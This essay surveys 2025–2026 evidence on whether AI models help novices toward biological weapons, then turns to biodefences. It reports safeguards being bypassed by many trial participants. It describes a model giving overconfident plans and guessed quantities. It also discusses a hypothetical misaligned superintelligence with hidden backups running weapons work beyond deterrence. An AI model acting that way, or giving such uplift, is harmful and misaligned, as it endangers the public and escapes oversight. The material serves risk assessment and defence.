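*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test in a real laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience and were randomly assigned to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that catch dangerous questions switched off. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the stages of producing a virus, and the virus used was harmless. The judges did not know who had used AI.

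Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. That interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, so AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

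The interval is this wide because so few people finished. The organisers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. They later calculated that, at the success rates they saw, a trial of this size had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the others, a gap not quite large enough to rule out chance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the organisers tracked across four of the tasks. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks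 estimated an uplift of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. But Hong and colleagues turned to this analysis only after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less weight.

Five people in the trial succeeded without AI. At that rate, if 1,000 determined novices had the same laboratory and the same eight weeks, about 66 would get this far using the internet alone, and a 1.4-fold uplift would add about 27. The 66 are the bigger problem for a defence that has to stop every attacker. However, getting this far does not mean that someone could make a weapon, because the trial supplied the equipment and materials, let people do the tasks separately, and simplified some of them.

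### Why written tests show more uplift

AI helps far more with desk work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that experts had taken, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information.

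In 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested how much AI helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan. One group had basic internet resources, another also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported that the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the group without it. With groups this small, one or two unusually able people could shift the result considerably. Of the seven companies the institute compared, only Anthropic had reported a trial of this kind by July 2025.

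The interval from the laboratory ends at 2.62 and the one from the written tests begins at 2.63, so they don't quite overlap. The difference can't be fully explained by AI giving people instructions but not manual skill. If AI raises the chance of getting the plan right from 20 to 80 per cent, and the practical work then succeeds one time in ten whoever made the plan, overall success rises from 2 to 8 per cent, which is still a fourfold increase. For the advantage to disappear, AI must have helped less with the planning than the written tests suggest.

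Time may be part of the reason. A person with eight weeks and a search engine can find much of what an AI model would have told them on the first day, but a person with only a few hours cannot. Another part is that the models' advice was often wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks of the trial participants who had used AI. One task began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who reached this step as choosing correctly, but according to the notebooks, only 29 went on to use materials and a method that could have worked.

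Twelve of the 29 succeeded, or 41 per cent. Lack of practical skill had looked like a severe barrier when 56 people were thought to have a sound plan, because the success rate was then only 21 per cent. The 41 per cent rate may overstate how easy the practical work was, because people who choose well are probably also more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so a new trial might find more uplift.

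The novices also made poor use of the models. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. In the laboratory, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and the AI group's belief that AI was helping them fell between the second and eighth weeks. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

### Developers' assessments in 2026

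After the planning trial, Anthropic and other companies tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few specialists whose knowledge a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

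Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, reports that the model scored 0.58 on a written test of practical virology, on which experts average 0.221. The company says it is hard to be sure whether the model crosses the lower threshold, so it treats the model as though it does. It concluded that the model does not cross the higher one, based mainly on the judgment of people who had tried to plan an attack with it. The biologists gave it a median of 2 for uplift on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert would have. One of the three chemists gave it 0.

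The participants' complaints were fairly consistent. The model kept returning to the same design, made optimistic plans and reassured people about obstacles until someone challenged it. Some of the quantities it gave turned out to be guesses. People who knew the field caught such errors, but novices carried them forward, which may be the best explanation of why AI helped the novices in the laboratory so little.

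Other results from the same assessment point towards more uplift. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model. The exercise was about defence, but it suggests that AI can close much of the gap between a competent biologist and a specialist.

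*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside commentary, agrees that the model probably falls short of the higher threshold but argues that the evidence is thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and the company had announced no outside check of its biological tests. One automated test may also have given the model too few resources; the commentary estimates that the human competitors had two to ten times as many.

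Anthropic released the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's results. Teams had 16 hours, or about two working days, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Even so, no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model does not cross the higher threshold, but he asks what score would have. The results improve a little each time, and he doubts that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump.

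Automatically scored tests have weaknesses too. Anthropic plans to drop one that scores DNA designs, partly because it can pass designs that would never produce a working virus and reject some that might. All these assessments also come from the company that sells the model, which has a commercial interest in the results. It has erred on the side of caution with the lower threshold, which means extra safeguards.

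### Viruses and proteins designed by AI

Some AI systems learn directly from genetic sequences and can propose new ones, whereas chatbots mostly recombine what people have already written. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such systems, called Evo, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The team tested about 300 designs, and Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that 16 infected and killed their bacteria.

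That success rate is remarkable for a whole genome, but it does not carry over to human disease. The team based its designs on a virus with about 5,000 genetic letters, against about 30,000 for the virus that causes Covid-19. The smaller virus only has to infect a single-celled organism that grows quickly in a dish, so the researchers could tolerate 19 failures for each success. A human pathogen has to survive an immune system and pass from one person to another. Nobody can observe how well a new pathogen spreads between people without infecting some. Attackers who guessed wrong might learn of it only after the release, when they had already exposed themselves to detection.

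AI has progressed faster in experiments on narrower biological tasks. Anthropic and the company Dyno Therapeutics gave Claude Mythos 5.1 measurements from a set of RNA molecules, without explaining what they meant, and asked it to design better molecules. The model matched the best of the 57 people from the top of the American job market to whom Dyno has given the same problem since 2018. In another test, the model had to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus's protein shell would still assemble. Using only general knowledge, it did better than a specialised protein model used in a simple way.

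These tests cover one property of one molecule. Anthropic describes them as necessary but insufficient signs that a model could design biological sequences, and calls the shell test a first step towards predicting harder properties, such as where a virus goes in the body. An epidemic depends on many such properties at once, and improving one can make another worse. But general and specialised tools are also merging. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer that he expects people to ask AI agents questions in plain language, and the agents to run the specialised tools for them.

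### Whether laboratory work will remain the obstacle

Some people saw the trial as proof that biology depends on tacit knowledge, skills that are hard to write down or teach. On this view, an AI model can provide instructions but not the skill to carry them out. Cells die, samples become contaminated, and a beginner often can't tell what went wrong. The Stanford biologist Drew Endy also considers the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk "relatively limited", according to Enikos' *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report on a New York Times analysis. He expects models built for biological research to have a larger effect.

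Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term "tacit knowledge" groups together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that people can learn to handle the basic tools in days with a supervisor or weeks without one. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, so basic skill is common. They argue that the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills.

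The trial gives them some support. The organisers had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half the novices without AI managed it. Nearly everyone failed the tasks that involved more planning, and the models gave much of their bad advice on those tasks. Manual skill therefore looks like a weaker barrier than many people had supposed, but judgment about what to do next still looks like a strong one. AI models are improving at this judgment, but the complaints about Mythos 5.1 show that they had not mastered it by September 2026.

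Making a germ is also only part of an attack. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a nerve agent but released it so badly on the Tokyo underground that it killed about a dozen people instead of hundreds or more. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates biological risks, told Transformer that the operational side of an attack is less well understood than the laboratory work. The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 rated it very strong on logistics, so the laboratory trial may have missed one of the ways AI would help most.

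AI models quickly overtook specialists on written tests, and people who are more worried about AI often say that experts have repeatedly underestimated it. But the one formal forecast for the laboratory trial was too high. Specialists and people with a strong forecasting record predicted that 12 per cent of novices would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. They overestimated novices in general, and they expected AI to more than double the success rate when it made no visible difference. The trial's confidence interval includes a 2.25-fold effect, so the forecasters may have been right about the ratio. Their error at least shows that people can overestimate what AI does in the physical world while underestimating what it does on written tests.

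Predictions about the next few years need the same caution. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, who also worked on Zhang and colleagues' study, expects AI's biological abilities to jump suddenly, as its hacking abilities recently did, and thinks a real incident with a biological weapon could follow within a year (The Irish Times, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). In the largest recent survey of opinion, researchers from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland questioned 272 specialists from 37 countries (MIT Sloan, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, 2026). The specialists rated 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They estimated a one in five chance that AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm within five years (Axios, *These 5 AI risks have the highest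 potential for catastrophe*, 2026).

The survey defines catastrophe broadly. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, the survey team's own summary, counts an outcome as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. Single hurricanes have cost more than $100 billion. The specialists gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of reaching this level within five years if nothing changes. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one doing so would be more than 85 per cent. Either the specialists think catastrophe by this definition is very likely, or they expect the same events to count under several headings, or their percentages reflect concern more than calculation. In any case, the survey is evidence of what people in the field believe, and the one-in-five figure covers far more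 than biology.

### When the attacker is an AI system

In all the uplift experiments a person asked the AI questions, and in the laboratory experiments a person also did the work. The danger to a cooperative arrangement comes instead from an AI system that is stronger than any expert and may direct laboratories itself. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, from October 2026, finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own or run unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous germ. Trials with novices cannot show how well a superintelligence would do such work.

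A superintelligence would not face some of the obstacles the experiments found. It would not misread its own advice, forget to ask the right question or accept a bad plan because it sounded confident. Novices often did worse than the models they were consulting, so removing the human user may increase capability more than improving the model would. A superintelligence would also by definition have strategic judgment, which experts found to be Mythos 5.1's main weakness.

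Physical work would still take time. Let f be the share of a project's time that goes on growing, waiting and measuring, and suppose that AI makes everything else k times as fast. The project then takes

f + (1 − f) / k

of its original time. If f is a half, a system that thinks a million times as fast as people only halves the total. This is the strongest form of the argument that laboratories are the bottleneck, and it does not depend on how clever the system is.

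It assumes that f stays the same, but better thinking can also save physical work. If four out of five attempts fail because the plan was wrong, a system that plans correctly avoids four fifths of the laboratory time as well, and the project takes a tenth of the original time. The system could also run many experiments in parallel. Among the novices with AI in the trial, 31 of the 60 who reached the practical stage of one task used a plan that could not have worked, so poor planning can waste a lot of work, at least for beginners. Experts would waste less, so a superintelligence would save less compared with them.

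The disagreement therefore depends on how well anyone can predict biological results without experiments. If a system could learn from existing data how a new germ would behave in people, it would need few laboratories, and little of its work would be visible from outside. Otherwise it would have to run tests, which take equipment, supplies and time and so give defenders a chance to notice. Predicting an epidemic is much harder than predicting whether a protein shell assembles, and the published experiments provide almost no evidence about how quickly that gap will close.

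Defenders with AI would face the same delays. A vaccine also has to be tested in cells, animals and people, and the biologist Kevin Esvelt argues that vaccines would come too late against a determined attacker. An attacker does not have to prove that a germ is safe, so if thinking becomes much easier while physical testing stays slow, the delay may hurt defenders more than attackers.

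## Tests and costs of protection against biological attack

To kill many people, an attacker has to obtain a germ, release it and let it spread, and defenders can step in at each point. They can try to stop anyone from making the weapon. If that fails, they have to notice the outbreak, keep the germ out of people's lungs, and find a vaccine or treatment before the germ reaches everyone.

### Before a release

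In August 2026 RAND, an American research organisation, published a plan of nine measures against people who use AI to make biological weapons (RAND, 2026). Three limit access to dangerous information and AI tools, for example by adding safeguards to openly available models and letting only approved users work with sensitive ones. One extends the checks that suppliers make on customers and products. Two look for misuse, by monitoring AI models as people use them and by passing warnings between companies, agencies and governments. The remaining three, which RAND counts as deterrents, are early warning, tracing an attack to its source, and rapid response to outbreaks.

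RAND expects access limits to stop a lone individual with little money or skill. A state or a well-funded group may get round them, so the plan relies more on detection and deterrence against such attackers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* describes what detection would look for. Someone who questions several AI models, approaches several DNA firms and buys materials from separate suppliers may look harmless to each of them. The pattern is visible only in the combined records, which no single company or government can collect alone.

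A misaligned superintelligence with hidden backups would have more resources than any group in RAND's plan and would be harder to deter. Most of the nine measures would at best delay it.

Orders for custom DNA are probably the best place to intervene. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, points out that DNA is the only item an attacker would buy that reveals which virus they want, because laboratories everywhere use the other supplies for ordinary medicine. But a buyer can avoid the DNA firms, at greater cost, by making DNA in-house with their own machine. Screening also relies on lists of known dangerous sequences, and CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists will not be enough once people can easily design new organisms.

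Safeguards on chatbots have a similar gap. The War on the Rocks essay, whose writer designs biological molecules with AI, argues that specialised tools matter more for engineering a virus than the latest chatbots, and that small teams can build those tools for a fraction of the cost. Many of the tools and much of the data are free to download. Steph Guerra, who led RAND's study, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that she would restrict only the data most open to misuse and let legitimate scientists apply for it. Requiring scientists to apply would still slow some research.

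For now, making an AI-designed virus also requires a trained technician, who might refuse or report the work. The same essay estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills, and predicts that automated laboratories will become more common in the 2030s. This safeguard will therefore probably be gone by the time several superintelligences share power.

### Noticing an outbreak

Public health laboratories mostly test for germs they already know. A PCR test copies a known stretch of genetic code until there is enough to measure, so it misses a germ that nobody has described. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample of sewage, air or mucus. Software can then search for unfamiliar sequences that are becoming steadily more common.

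*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, another RAND study (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), calculates that to catch a germ that infects much of the population before anyone feels ill, the United States would need to sequence 145 billion short fragments a day from the toilet waste of aircraft at ten major airports, and another 16 million longer fragments a day from the noses of 10,000 volunteers. These figures are based on assumed properties of the germ, so they specify what a system would need and do not show how well one performs.

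*The Four Pillars*, a plan for surviving the worst biological attacks, aims to recognise any new germ at least a month before most of the world would have caught it. If infections double every three days, the alarm has to come when about one person in a thousand has caught the germ, because nine more doublings, or 27 days, would take it to half of humanity. It estimates that a first worldwide detection system would cost less than $100 million a year, or about a cent per person.

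Delay uses up this margin quickly. If a week passes between collecting a sample and raising the alarm, infections grow fivefold and 20 days remain. A slower germ leaves more time but may give fewer other signs. HIV usually takes eight to ten years to cause severe illness, and it spread for decades before scientists discovered it in the 1980s. An airborne germ with a similar delay could infect most people before doctors saw anything unusual.

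*The Four Pillars* argues that detection should favour the defender in the long run, because an AI able to disguise a germ should also be able to recognise one, and checking is usually easier than designing. That may be too hopeful, because the defender has to predict what an unfamiliar sequence will do in a human body months later. An attacker could also rehearse against a copy of the defender's software, if it can get one.

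### Lamps and filters

*222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* (Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of far-UVC ceiling lamps in a room at Columbia University where staff clean the cages of laboratory mice. The used bedding releases a mouse virus that is harmless to people into the air. The team switched four lamps on and off in alternate weeks over four months, and the air contained 99.8 per cent less infectious virus when they were on (confidence interval 98.2 to 99.9). In a laboratory chamber, this virus had resisted the light better than influenza and a human coronavirus, which suggests that the lamps would work at least as well on those. However, the result comes from only 20 measurements, and air moved through the room so unevenly that nobody knows how much light each particle received.

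Trials in care homes have tested whether ultraviolet light and air filters reduce infections. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-year trial in four South Australian homes, which alternated periods with and without conventional ultraviolet units in their corridors, lobbies and dining rooms. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two Danish homes that had far-UVC lamps, one in its common rooms and the other in both common rooms and bedrooms, with ten that had none. *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes* (University of Bristol) describes the largest trial, which randomly assigned 91 English homes to spend a winter with or without portable HEPA filters, which trap nearly all fine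 particles.

| Trial | Device | Infections compared with homes or periods without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shoubridge and colleagues | Conventional ultraviolet in common areas | 9 per cent fewer (range: 23 per cent fewer to 9 per cent more) |
| Kristensen and colleagues | Far-UVC in common rooms | 88 per cent fewer (66 to 96 per cent fewer) |
| Kristensen and colleagues | Far-UVC in common rooms and bedrooms | 31 per cent fewer (77 per cent fewer to 107 per cent more) |
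| University of Bristol | Portable HEPA filters | No difference |

The 88 per cent figure is too high to trust. The home with lamps in more rooms did worse than the home with fewer, which makes no sense if the lamps were responsible. The study did not assign homes at random, staff cleaned some homes more often than others, and one member of the team works for the company that makes the lamps. The count also included urinary infections, many of which come from a patient's own bacteria. Kristensen and colleagues call their results preliminary and want a randomised trial.

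Shoubridge and colleagues had planned their trial to detect a halving of infections, so it could easily miss a smaller effect. After the trial had run much longer than planned, they added an analysis of the running total of infections, which found 12.2 per cent fewer infections per week with the units on. That reduction is plausible for units that cleaned the air only in shared spaces.

The English result reflects how people used the filters more than how well filters can work. *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre in Minnesota, reports that the trial counted a home as compliant if its filters ran at least 20 per cent of the time. Staff mostly kept them on the quietest setting, and one resident switched off the nearest unit to save electricity. Two air specialists calculated that the filters cleaned each room's air only once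 or twice an hour, while the American health authorities recommend five times. Alastair Hay, who led the trial, replied that it shows what filters achieve in ordinary homes with ordinary difficulties. Both sides have a point, since filters that have to run for decades will be operated by people who find them noisy.

A French trial may settle more of this. According to its published plan, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, researchers installed 848 units in 12 nursing homes, and hidden filters block the light in some of them so that nobody can tell which are working. The trial's second and last winter was due to end in April 2026.

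All these trials took place in ordinary winters. A lamp in a dining room does not prevent infections caught in a bedroom. If half of all infections happen in rooms with lamps, and the lamps prevent 90 per cent of those, total infections fall by only 45 per cent. In a deadly epidemic people would presumably leave the filters running and put lamps in more rooms, so the effect could be larger, but no trial has tested that.

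The cost of cleaning a room's air depends on the room's size. Engineers rate lamps and filters by equivalent air changes, the number of times an hour fresh air would have to replace the room's air to remove as many live germs as the device does. Jeff Kaufman's *Contra Binder on far UVC and filtration* compares a $500 far-UVC lamp with the cheapest filter he could find. The table shows what each hourly air change costs over five years.

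| Room | Lamp | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| 30 square metres, filter at full speed | $53 | $53 |
| 30 square metres, filter at a quieter half speed | $53 | $106 |
| 240 square metres, filter at half speed | $230 | $848 |
| The same with a 6-metre ceiling, filter at half speed | $316 | $2,035 |

A lamp's light travels further in a big room and so reaches more germs, while a filter cleans the same volume of air in a room of any size. Damon Binder, whose analysis Kaufman was answering, accepted the point about large rooms but thought Kaufman might have overestimated how much performance a filter loses at lower speed. The lamp figures come from a computer model and use the median of 25 bacteria and viruses. The same lamp in the small room gives between 0.4 and 44 air changes an hour, depending on the microbe. Lamps alone might therefore protect a room well against one germ and hardly at all against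 another. Filters catch particles by size, whatever they contain, which is a good reason to have both.

Giving everyone a $500 lamp and replacing it every five years would cost roughly $100 per person a year, or about 0.8 per cent of world output. That is a tenth of the $1,000 used earlier to illustrate the cost of protection. Rich countries would have to provide the money. One of Kaufman's readers calculated that even the cheap lamp costs more than nine months' pay at Nigeria's minimum wage.

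The safety evidence is fairly good. Far-UVC barely penetrates the outer layers of the skin and eye, and in 2022 the American body that recommends workplace limits raised the daily limit from 23 millijoules per square centimetre to 160 for eyes and 480 for skin. In *Far-UVC Light*, a presentation to the American drug regulator, Brenner (2025) cites a 66-week study of 96 hairless mice and tests on human volunteers, and concludes that the lamps are safe within those limits. He reports that ozone, which the light produces from oxygen in the air, becomes a significant problem only when lamps exceed the limits in very airtight rooms. Brenner leads the laboratory that ran the mouse-room test and has long promoted the technology. No study has followed people exposed for a lifetime.

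### Respirators

Masks can protect people in places with no lamp or filter. *The Four Pillars* favours the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber mask with replaceable filters. A typical one lets in less than 1 per cent of particles, which gives it a protection factor of 100. It costs between $20 and $80, lasts more than ten years in storage, and works for six months before it needs new filters. If the masks also filter exhaled air, two people wearing them get a combined factor of 10,000.

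Those factors assume that the mask fits and stays on. If someone wears a mask with a factor of 100 during 95 per cent of their exposure and takes it off for the rest, they breathe in about 6 per cent of the germs they would inhale without it, so their actual protection factor is about 17. A mask with a factor of 10,000 would raise that only to 20. Wearers therefore need clean rooms where they can eat and sleep.

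Not everyone needs a respirator if most people can stay at home. *The Four Pillars* cites estimates that 12 to 45 million Americans would have to keep working to prevent the collapse of power, water and hospitals, and projects that 30 million respirators could be ready by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million. If other countries need the same proportion of workers, the world would need roughly 300 million to 1.1 billion respirators. At $20 each, they would cost $6 billion to $22 billion, which is probably the best value of any measure here. Patel and colleagues recommend a similar stockpile and enough air cleaning for 2.5 equivalent air changes an hour in every vital workplace.

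The two proposals do not independently support each other, because Open Philanthropy, the foundation whose biosecurity team devised the four pillars, also helped fund the RAND study. Patel and colleagues assume a nearly ideal response, in which officials act quickly and the public follows instructions. The masks would have to reach workers within about a day, and most workers would never have worn one before. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* therefore proposes storing masks for the workers who would need them, and suggests that steady orders could lead manufacturers to make masks that need no individual fitting.

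### Vaccines

Messenger RNA vaccines give cells the instructions for making a piece of a germ. According to an article in War on the Rocks (2026), designers can write those instructions within hours of having the germ's genetic sequence. Testing and manufacture take far longer. *The Defender's Advantage* gives the record as 326 days, for the first Covid-19 vaccines, and says the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder, aims to cut this to 100 days.

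Even a vaccine ready in 100 days could come too late. If infections doubled every three days and nothing slowed them, a single case would become 8.2 billion in 99 days. Barriers would have to slow the spread until the vaccine was ready. Suppose that defenders notice the germ when one person in a thousand has caught it and that barriers stretch the doubling time to 20 days. Infections would then multiply 32-fold in 100 days and reach about 3 per cent of humanity, or 260 million people. With a doubling time of ten days, nearly everyone would have caught the germ before the first dose.

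Vaccine protection also fades. *The Defender's Advantage* cites American data on children and adolescents in which a Covid-19 vaccine's protection against hospital admission fell from 52 per cent in the first four months to 19 per cent after a year. A broader approach is to stimulate the immune system as a whole instead of training it on one germ. Semafor's *Single vaccine could protect against all respiratory pathogens* (2026) reports that a nasal spray of this kind reduced infections with several viruses and bacteria for about three months, but only in mice. Intercept Fund's *Ending respiratory infections* notes that drugs with such broad effects can overstimulate the immune system, so developers have to avoid making them too narrow or too broad.

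### Whether the measures add up

Buterin estimates that all this could cut transmission ten- to twentyfold. In *My response to AI 2027* he suggests a fourfold reduction from cleaner air, threefold from infected people learning at once that they should stay at home, and 1.5-fold from a stronger immune system, which multiply to an 18-fold reduction. He concludes that even measles could no longer spread.

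Measles has a reproduction number of 12 to 18 in a population without immunity. An 18-fold cut would reduce that to between 0.7 and 1, so at the upper end an outbreak would not shrink. A tenfold cut, the lower end of Buterin's range, would reduce it to between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles would still spread.

Each factor is also open to doubt. *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* estimates that installing ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light on a massive scale would cut the transmission of a measles-like germ by 68 per cent. That is about a threefold cut instead of a fourfold one, which lowers the total to 14. The threefold cut from testing requires very fast results. If people are equally infectious on each of six days, everyone would have to isolate completely after two. If only four in five obey, those four would have to isolate after one day. The evidence is weakest for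 the immune factor, since the nasal spray has worked only in animals.

Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent, so that each removes the same share of whatever infections the others leave. It also assumes that the measures reach everyone. The earlier formula for partial protection covers the case where they do not. If f is now the share of contacts that have all three protections, spread evenly, and people mix at random, the reproduction number becomes

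R₀ × (1 − f + f/18)

where R₀ is the number without protection. With 80 per cent of contacts protected, this gives:

| R₀ | R with everyone protected | R with 80 per cent protected | Share of contacts that must have protection to get below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 71 per cent |
| 15 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 99 per cent |
| 18 | 1.0 | 4.4 | Not even 100 per cent is enough |

The measures could therefore succeed with large gaps against a germ about as contagious as the first strain of Covid-19, but a gap of 2 per cent would be too much against one as contagious as measles. The distribution of the gaps also matters. If each of the three measures misses a different, randomly chosen fifth of contacts, an R₀ of 15 falls to about 2.1 instead of 3.7, since few contacts go without any protection. If the same poor districts miss all three measures and their people mostly meet one another, the germ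 will spread there almost as if nobody had protection.

### Bodies, code and barriers

Kevin Esvelt, who works on evolutionary engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out a more basic objection to relying on vaccines in September 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog, Noahpinion. Suppose an adversary can generate a thousand variants of a virus that evade existing immunity, and each has only a 0.1 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is then about 63 per cent. Esvelt writes that vaccines would reliably fail against such an attacker. He adds that AI models that can do this do not exist yet, although one has already described to him a form of biological weapon he had not known was possible.

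Defenders would not need a thousand vaccines, because they could ignore the variants that fail. But they would learn which variants worked only after those had started to spread, and would then face the 100-day wait each time. The attacker could also have another batch of variants ready.

The War on the Rocks essay takes a calmer view of the near future. The Stanford team's AI-designed bacteriophages that survived were at least 92 per cent identical to a known virus, and the essay concludes that defence against known pandemics is still the foundation of defence against AI. But it also reports that the success rate for designing proteins that attach to a chosen target rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half in 2025. Designing such proteins is much easier than designing a virus, but a comparable improvement in virus design would make Esvelt's 0.1 per cent look low, and a superintelligence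 might not need many attempts.

Smith, like Wiblin in his interview with Buterin, contrasts bodies with code. People may be able to make software nearly impregnable, but they cannot do the same for the human body because they do not understand it well enough and cannot change it freely enough. "Our bodies will never be fortresses," he writes, and he concludes that much of the defence has to happen outside them. Buterin is less sure about this limit. He thinks a civilisation able to cure ageing could also make a wearable device that prints and injects medicines as needed. If he is right, the contrast holds for present medicine but may not hold once several superintelligences exist. People would still depend on whichever AI designed the device.

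*The Four Pillars* builds its case on the ability of filters to stop germs that no one has identified. A defender who prepares a medicine for each germ on a list will lose to an attacker who uses an unlisted germ or an altered version of a listed one. The Soviet weapons programme, for instance, engineered a strain of plague to resist more than 15 antibiotics. Any germ has to enter the body to do harm, and the lungs are the hardest entrance to guard, because people cannot stop breathing for long and because water, food and surfaces are easier to clean than air. Rich countries have nearly eliminated epidemics from dirty water but still have influenza epidemics.

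Physical barriers are the best answer to Esvelt, because a thousand variants would all meet the same filter. People can also inspect, replace and improve barriers, as they can code. They will still need medicine, because they cannot live behind masks for ever. According to 80,000 Hours, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme, and his team think their whole plan could at least halve the risk of extinction from the worst biological catastrophes. That could still leave half the risk, and the estimate comes from the people who proposed the plan.

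### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks and DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be a cell with every such molecule reversed.

Immune defences might barely detect a mirror cell or be unable to break it down, because they recognise invaders largely by molecular shape and the body's enzymes fit only the usual forms. Animals and plants could have the same problem. *The Four Pillars* describes an extreme case in which one such organism infects people, livestock and crops, survives in soil and dust, and spreads worldwide within several months.

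In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror cells, published a warning in the journal *Science*. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders should not pay for attempts. They thought building one was probably at least a decade away. Researchers discussed the warning at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, and the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund promotes further discussion. Patel and colleagues used three test cases for American defences, one of which was a germ that persists in the environment.

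A voluntary agreement may well stop the scientists who accept it, and for now only highly skilled laboratories could make progress towards a mirror cell, but the agreement would not restrain a misaligned AI.

Filters and ultraviolet lamps should still work against mirror cells. A filter catches a mirror cell like any other particle of the same size, and ordinary ultraviolet light damages a molecule and its mirror image equally. Disinfectants such as bleach do not depend on handedness either. In a normal epidemic the source is another person, who can wear a mask or stay at home, but mirror cells could spread from soil, which cannot be contained in these ways.

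Time spent outside then matters most. Suppose somebody spends two hours a day outdoors in a mask with a protection factor of 100, and the other 22 in a building that keeps out all but one germ in 10,000. They breathe in about a thousandth of what an unprotected person would, and nine tenths of that comes from the two hours outdoors. A better building could remove at most the other tenth, but a mask with a factor of 1,000 would cut the total by about four fifths.

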